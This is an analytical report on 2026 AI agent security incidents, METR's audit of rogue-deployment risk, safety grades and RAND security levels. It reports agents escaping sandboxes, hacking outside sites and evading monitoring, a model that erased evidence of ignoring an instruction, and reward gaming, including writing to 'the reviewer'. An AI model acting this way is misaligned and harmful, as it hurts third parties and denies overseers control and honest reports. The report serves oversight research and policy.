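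Google and OpenAI, by contrast, each knew about their incidents at least six weeks before the public did. The Australian government was partly responsible for OpenAI's delay, because it knew for the last 14 days. But OpenAI had also chosen not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, until Reuters reported it in September. By 18 September, according to news reports quoted in the Australian emails, OpenAI was promising to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

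### Tens of thousands of incidents

The published cases are a small part of what the companies have been investigating. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, and that the total could grow much larger. Her unnamed sources counted any episode in which a model took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as getting round a guardrail, escaping a sandbox, setting up a message board, hijacking a website or trying to avoid monitoring.

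The definition covers both failed and successful attempts, whether in tests or real use. Some of the tests resembled red-teaming, in which staff try to make a model misbehave so that they can correct it. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies.

A count like this also depends on how much testing a company does. Mills' sources said developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a company does 500,000 runs and 2% of them involve some misbehaviour, it has 10,000 incidents. If it doubles its testing, it has 20,000, even though its models behave the same. The rate depends on the tests as well. Mills cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, but Anthropic had designed those tasks so that the model could not solve them without escaping.

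There is also no agreed way to count incidents. Anthropic treats six runs as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same company. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents but counts as one incident. A lower count can therefore reflect more serious activity. The count also depends on the threshold for including a case. Anthropic's wider search flagged millions of transcripts but found only four serious cases.

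The most useful figure published since then comes from Information Age, which reported that by early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 outside organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. The figure excludes misbehaviour that stayed inside a test, but it gives little indication of how badly each organisation was affected. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. It goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so the number of organisations may rise.

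### One supplier's mistake or a wider lack of skill

When only OpenAI and Anthropic had come forward, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Two more developers have since disclosed cases, but Constantin gives a good reason to be careful about counting them separately. Irregular has confirmed that the cases from its tests at all four companies were the same issue. One badly configured test environment is weaker evidence of what the models can do than four independent losses of control would be, and it mostly shows how the developers manage a supplier.

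The supplier had about 35 employees. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the isolation controls had not been set up as intended, and the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. But the problem had affected tests since at least January without anybody noticing.

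Irregular was also slow to reveal how many clients it had exposed. On 7 August it declined to say whether there were others besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), though it later said it had already told Google by then. A week after that refusal, it published a long post-mortem that didn't give the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that its ambiguous wording made several compromises sound like one (The Blaze, 2026, *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*).

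The shared cause weakens the case that models are breaking out everywhere, but it is a much weaker excuse for the developers. Each had trusted a supplier's barrier and, as far as the record shows, none noticed at the time that it was missing. Anthropic accepts that it would have helped to check the internet connections before the tests, watch the logs live or read the transcripts more thoroughly, none of which required new research. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes software Anthropic had built by 31 August that detects when a model unexpectedly gains internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

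Nothing in these cases suggests that a developer wanted its models to attack strangers. The failures seem to come from a lack of routine care, which is a matter of skill and habit. Lahav's mention of time pressure complicates this a little, because a developer's priorities affect how much time it allows for checking a test.

Anthropic made a similar argument about its models, describing the July cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had orders to attack and false information about where it was. This argument is persuasive for much of what happened, but less persuasive for what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised that a company was real. Anthropic itself said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that by September this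 behaviour worried the company most.

Two other cases don't fit the explanation, because fixing Irregular's settings would not have prevented them. OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal was given a research question, and nobody had told it to attack anything. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it access.

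There is some evidence that testers can avoid such incidents. METR (2026) announced on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That result is provisional, and Anthropic's first scan missed a case.

The low harm is the best argument for treating these cases as test errors, but the developers' containment did little to keep it low. The registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package, and Gemini and Anthropic's research model stopped on their own. No developer in the table stopped a break-in while it was happening. A model with a more destructive aim would have had the same weeks or months before anyone at the company looked, so the lack of detection is a more general failing than the missing barrier at Irregular.

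## What an outside inspection of four companies found

Before any of these break-ins became public, METR had examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and came out on 19 May. It was a pilot for a larger plan, described in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), to regularly assess whether the industry as a whole posed a serious near-term risk of losing control of its systems.

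Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought. Each company also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used AI, how the company monitored that use and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what non-public information METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report.

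Most outside testing covers one model shortly before its release. METR instead assessed each company as a whole, and it intends to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of model releases. Its assessment includes things that no test of a model can measure, such as how closely the company watches its agents, because a model that is fairly safe when the company reads its logs can be dangerous when its behaviour is ignored.

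It also includes models that customers never see. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR published on 26 June, the day OpenAI's agents took over administrator rights to the package service. No pre-release test would have covered the internal research model behind most of the later attack. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a second unreleased OpenAI model, which got onto the internet and published benchmark results it had been told to keep private. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

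### Means, motive and opportunity

METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how robust one would be against the company's security and monitoring. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

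The evidence on what agents could do came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and what the companies told METR about their own use of agents. Agents did best on work where success is easy to check, finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do. An agent would need those abilities to stay hidden from people looking for it, so METR thought a rogue deployment could start but not last.

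To assess motive, METR collected 44 cases of agents that had already misbehaved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The cases came from public documents, METR's own tests, and private disclosures by the companies. METR rated each case by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its instructions and how much it had done to conceal this. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use a particular piece of software and then added code to erase the evidence.

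METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. But agents can do damage without seeking power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to find out how their test was scored, according to METR's later inquiry.

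On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models could not do hard tasks without reasoning at length in words, so a company that reads the reasoning has a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. The four companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. After such training, the reasoning might no longer reveal what the model was really doing. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour.

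### The forecast and the summer

METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months". When METR published this, the trouble at OpenAI had already started. The earliest known misuse of the package service came about a month earlier, 35 days after METR's assessment period ended.

Whether the July operation counts as a rogue deployment depends on how strictly one reads the definition. OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, but nobody had given them permission to coordinate with one another or take control of a server. The operation was far too large to be called small.

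The evidence on robustness is less clear. METR had said that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Those limits seem to have held. When OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs on 19 July, the agents did not prevent them. But by then the agents had been misusing the package service for three months, and had regained access after OpenAI rebuilt it.

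OpenAI's agents kept hacking for two months mainly because the staff who noticed them let them continue, although The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says nobody realised. METR's reassurance applied to a company that was actively investigating, which OpenAI was not doing for most of this period.

The forecast was therefore right that more serious operations were coming, but it is hard to say whether agents had become better at surviving a determined response, because the published summary gives no number for robustness and the summer's events were not a controlled repeat of the spring assessment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, describes a wider version of this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems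 might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to set confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, but no second report seems to have appeared by the start of December. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers one company and one question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted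 that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team deeper, employee-like access, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But the only inspection covering all four companies dates from March, before nearly all the incidents that would now make people want one.

### What METR could not insist on

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only minor edits in response. METR calls this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

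METR also discloses the compromises it made. A company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Participants could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

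The biggest drawback for readers is the lack of comparisons between the companies. A conclusion about "internal agents" in general would read the same whether all four companies were equally careful or one was much worse than the rest, so a government deciding which company to inspect would learn little from it. Still, the four competitors may have agreed to be inspected together only because METR would not rank them.

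METR also depended on what the companies knew about themselves. Anthropic did not discover Claude's January break-in until August, so it could not have told METR about it in the spring. Better access could have solved this only if METR had searched the raw records itself. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR asked developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Under METR's proposal, those researchers would have access to the training data and be able to run the models involved.

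### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades named companies, which METR avoided doing. The Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, from July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute gathered public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area against absolute standards, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades. The table covers four of the six areas and includes a column for METR's pilot.

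| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | In METR's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B- | Yes (as Google) |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F | D | No |
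| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The four companies that METR inspected hold the top four places in the public grading. The five with the lowest grades are the ones outsiders know least about, and METR's finding does not cover them. Public grading at least covers companies that have not invited inspectors in. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

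The industry's weakest area is "existential safety", which concerns whether a company could keep control of much more capable systems. The Institute writes that no company exceeds C- here, although the best grade in its table is D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused instead on the finding that the four leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

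Some of the advice to individual companies is more useful than the grades. The reviewers told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. They used evidence gathered up to 3 June, so they had identified a real weakness before the Hugging Face attack. They could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives.

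The grades are weak evidence about containment. By 3 June, models from all of the top three companies had got out of their tests, but none of this was public, so the grades don't reflect it. Those three companies also earned their best grades for information sharing. Sharing information is good, but it is also the easiest thing to judge from documents, and a company can describe its safeguards well without checking that they work.

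eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers not to treat the scores as certificates of how safely a model performs in use, since they combine technical work with governance and transparency. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, questions what first place means when the winner, Anthropic, faces questions about whether its technology helped target a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used it. The overall grade puts military work and the control of agents into one number, so it cannot answer either question well.

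The graders' independence is open to question too. The Future of Life Institute, which published *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. One of the seven reviewers leads Encode, which also campaigns for regulation. The grades may still be right, but outsiders cannot check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the academics, because the Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

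### Are safeguards missing in internal use?

Two researchers at the think tank GovAI made a more specific charge at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. Gioino (2026) reported it in Fortune on 2 October, in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Alan Chan said that models inside the companies had not necessarily had much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He said this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not name any. He also suspected that the safety tests companies publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which staff have been using the model.

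Chan is well placed to hear about such things, since he had just published a paper with senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the word "safeguards" covers both filters and monitoring, and a company has a better excuse for switching off filters during a test than for switching off monitoring. OpenAI's hacking tests had neither. Anthropic acknowledged that the Claude models that broke into three organisations also lacked the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

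Those examples come from tests, and the evidence from everyday internal work is more mixed. METR found working monitors at the companies it inspected, and OpenAI was monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents. The best support for Chan's view outside testing is the Medicare case, in which OpenAI's agent was doing ordinary research without the safeguards of the public models.

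## Whether the companies could stop a model from being stolen

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could switch off the research model behind most of it, but could not have switched off a stolen copy. A thief can run one without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, so the developer permanently loses control of it.

Theft also gives everyone else less warning of an advance. GPT-4 existed for six months before its release. If a foreign intelligence service had copied it after the first month, that service would have had the model five months before the public did. A thief has good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer may not notice it, so outsiders might have no warning.

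Running a stolen model costs almost nothing compared with training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words).

### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the great majority of these against real targets. The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by skill, time and money, and defined each security level by the class it should stop.

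| Level | Attack it should stop | Resources RAND assumes | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with good access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
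| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | A handful of operations by the strongest states |

The attacker's budget is a thousand times larger at SL5 than at SL3, and RAND is less confident that an SL5 system would stop its attackers. RAND defines the first four levels as systems that can "likely" stop their attackers, but SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

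SL3 mainly reduces the number of ways an attacker could get in. Authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer assumes that attackers may know of unreported software flaws or already work for the company. It therefore keeps two independent layers of security, runs a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and pays an elite outside team to try to break in. It also requires its suppliers to meet its own security standard.

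SL5 would change how the whole company works. Apart from the copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and even people with permission cannot carry much data out of the room. Everyone who goes in is supervised. Hardware and software come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier, and an attacker has to get through eight independent layers of security. If a critical system breaks, staff are not allowed to connect outside equipment to fix it, so it may stay broken for longer.

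RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Customers use AI models over the internet, and RAND did not believe existing products and standard methods could defend any internet-connected system against a determined, capable state.

A company can't make up for a weakness in one place by spending more in another, because a thief may need only one good route. Eight of the 38 routes are probably beyond criminals but within reach of states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight. States can also keep trying, and RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 operations of the SL4 class a year. If a company faces 20 such attempts and has an independent 95% chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

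### Where the companies stand

In the latest outside estimate, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper cited security assessments and two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* summarises the companies' replies, neither of which disputes the rating. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more to withstand advanced state attacks. OpenAI said the security of its models was a core priority and that it had many layers of protection, some using AI.

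An essay from earlier in the year, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts frontier developers at about SL3. The estimate is informal, and the essay doesn't explain its basis. The essay adds that Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure, which allows only approved programs to run. Neither estimate comes with a published audit, and RAND says that judging whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and even controversial.

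The companies' own statements are hard to place on RAND's scale. Anthropic introduced a security standard called ASL-3 in May 2025, along with its Claude Opus 4 model. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the standard included limits on outbound network traffic. These limits rely on the size of the weights, which run to terabytes for the largest models. Copying a two-terabyte model over a network limited to one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice.

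Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". When Anthropic adopted ASL-3, the standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or employees who could request access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic had added the exception for employees shortly before declaring the standard met. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company could have met Anthropic's standard and still fallen just short of SL3. That fits the Financial Times' estimate quite well.

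Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 for any developer whose AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. In its roadmap, Anthropic describes such AI as plausible as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but its target date for a broad security upgrade is 1 July 2027, so the AI could arrive before the upgrade is complete.

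Anthropic has also changed its mind about isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted they were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little of this effort into the physical security those environments would also need.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security levels from SL2 to about SL4, with the highest level for AI that does research almost without people. The company said the recommendations were for the industry as a whole and that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* listed security measures for models at its "High" level but did not specify which attackers they should stop, and it left the standard for "Critical" models to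 be written later. Neither framework committed its company to SL5.

The July break-in is better evidence of OpenAI's security than its written commitments are. A company at SL3 assumes that attackers can exploit unknown flaws and keeps a second layer of security behind the first. The agents needed flaws in only one shared service to get out, and they later read hundreds of OpenAI's passwords and keys. This makes a secure SL3 rating for OpenAI's research network hard to believe. The break-in doesn't show that a thief could have reached the weights, which may have had further protection.

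### Research ideas are harder to protect

A thief who cannot get the weights may still learn how the company made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to cover this risk. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A single training method can exist as code, as an internal document and in the heads of the people who developed it, so securing one copy does little to protect the method. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very short. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that the central idea behind the transformer, the design modern language models are based on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

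Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, so a thief who obtained a year's worth of these improvements could match the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power. Unlike stolen weights, which provide one finished model, stolen ideas can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But using them takes chips, data and skilled engineers, so they are most useful to a strong rival.

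Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes for stealing ideas. Six are new to this framework, including getting people to talk and learning from former employees. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about people, who can accidentally give away a secret in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Even amateurs could use several of the routes, because these depend on carelessness, such as exposed passwords.

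RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that each person knows only what their work requires. At the second of its five levels of protection for ideas, the company informally limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. At the third, the company formally defines the compartments and controls access to them. At the fifth, nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, nobody works on the protected ideas from home, and the company restricts travel and may provide living quarters on site.

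The theft of an idea is also harder to detect afterwards. A rival that catches up suddenly may have stolen a method or discovered it independently, and its products may look the same either way. After a theft, outsiders could easily conclude that the leading company never had much of a lead.

### Known thefts and leaks

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recovered. It cited Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic involved information or access rather than a copy of the weights.

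*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. OpenAI told its employees and board that spring, but not the public or the FBI. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the public learned of the intrusion more than a year after the company did, when The New York Times revealed it in July 2024. The public record does not show how long the hacker went unnoticed. The case shows why RAND worries about stolen ideas, since an intruder can learn a great deal from staff discussions without getting near a model.

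The case of Claude Mythos Preview is better documented. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The same day, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Fortune (2026) reported that the group had used information other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, to guess where to find the model.

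The group used Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for hacking, and still had access when Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a supplier, so it may have learned of the problem from the journalists. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the supplier's systems.

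The group gained access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off that access. Because RAND's levels mostly concern the weights, the incident doesn't prove that Anthropic fell short of SL3. But SL3 also requires suppliers to be as secure as the developer, and this supplier failed on the first day. In March, Anthropic had exposed information about Mythos through a badly configured publishing system and had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. An attacker wouldn't have needed the resources of a state to exploit any of these lapses.

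Rivals can also copy much of what a model can do without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based companies had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation is one of RAND's 38 routes, but it works only if the copier can put questions to the model. A model used only inside the company is therefore much safer from distillation than a released one, and the greater danger to it is theft of the weights.

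The short list of known cases is only weak evidence that the companies are secure. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Skilled intruders usually go undetected for years. The Mythos group became known because someone gave a reporter a demonstration, which a foreign intelligence service would not do.

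### What SL5 would cost

SL5 would take years to reach because much of it consists of buildings, people and supply chains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any company that expects to need their highest level to start planning early, since secure facilities take years to build and approve. Vetting enough staff also takes a long time. A company that waited until it had a dangerous model would have to stop using it or run it for years without the protection it needed.

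RAND expected in 2024 that companies would also need help from the national security community to build a full SL5 system. According to Newsit, experts who spoke to the Financial Times wanted companies and governments to cooperate more closely, because governments know things about foreign intelligence services that companies do not.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways to organise developers' security. In the lightest, developers choose their own security practices while the government offers help such as test attacks on their systems and vetting of their staff. Two others would certify developers, one through an industry body and the other as a condition of selling to the federal government. The strictest would set standards by law, with inspections and penalties. This approach has the best chance of protecting models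 from hostile states, but would burden companies the most.

One objection to strict secrecy is that it slows research, because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas and compartments are meant to prevent that. Newsit also notes that tighter controls could delay new models while the companies are racing each other. A company that moved to SL5 alone would be the only one slowed down, which helps to explain why Anthropic and Google DeepMind make their strongest protections depend on what others do.

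The benefit is also uncertain. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to its weights to a few dozen people at most. But even if SL5 could not keep out the strongest states, it would stop many weaker attackers who could get past SL3.

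Secrecy could also hide dangers from the people who need to know about them. If a company restricts what each team can see, it could become more common for one team to know of a danger while the people who should respond do not, as happened with the agents' message board at OpenAI. Outsiders would find it even harder to learn of dangers, because a company can cite security to withhold embarrassing facts as well as facts that would help attackers. Anthropic already removes parts of its public roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers, although its full-time employees and board can read the complete version. Secrecy can also keep the public uninformed without stopping spies. In the 1940s, Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb before the American public did.

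These are good arguments against secrecy without oversight but weaker ones against security in general. The strictest system that Mitch and colleagues describe includes incident reports, quarterly risk reports and protection for whistleblowers. Some security measures would also make it easier to spot misbehaving agents. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and have AI search them for signs of theft, disloyal employees and models acting against instructions. A developer could start on this without building anything like an SL5 facility. If the state imposed SL5, its inspectors might learn far more about internal-only models than any outsider does now, while the public might learn less.

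## What the companies did when caution had a price

Tight security slows research, and so does stopping to find out why a model misbehaves. A developer that accepts these delays while its rivals carry on loses time, computing power or sales. Such sacrifices are therefore better evidence that a company takes safety seriously than its executives' statements are, unless a company interested only in profit would have done the same. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work or held back a model several times in 2026.

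| Date (2026) | Company | What it stopped or gave up | Length | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Reinforcement learning already done on Mythos Preview | Three days of training | The model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Faulty environments |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Break-ins during tests |
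| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Internal safety tests |
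| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI halted the research-cluster runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which could restart. The two-week pause it announced on 18 August went further and covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI attributed this pause to both the break-in and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

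OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller runs continued throughout. OpenAI pointed out in its policy newsletter that it had not paused all research, training or products.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It did say that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. Heath (2026) called this a substantial tax and thought the August decision would have moved OpenAI's share price if the company had been publicly listed. The monitoring may be a more convincing sacrifice than the pause, because it continues to use computing power after the pause ends.

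The September pause was shorter but broader, because it also stopped OpenAI's staff from running frontier models internally. OpenAI attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), tied it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

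OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's 23 October post about what it did before resuming. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI chose these conditions and judged for itself whether it had met them.

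Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable standard of safety. By that test, an 11-day pause could be long enough, but outsiders would need to know the standard to judge whether it was.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this, citing The Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is probably the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up a product launch over its own test results. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, reports that the company had also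 cut off internal access to another model, trained for very long tasks. Staff using that model had seen kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed.

### What Anthropic gave up

In February, Anthropic rolled back Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing code comments to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training environments and resumed training, losing three days' work. It disclosed this on 31 August, about six months later.

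This was sensible, but it is weak evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices. Three days is a small loss, and a model that games its rewards is also a worse product, so a company that cared only about sales might well have done the same.

The work in April cost more. Anthropic was building training environments faster than it could check them, and it found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs, which it tries to avoid. It froze changes to the environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features, including some that customers would have paid for.

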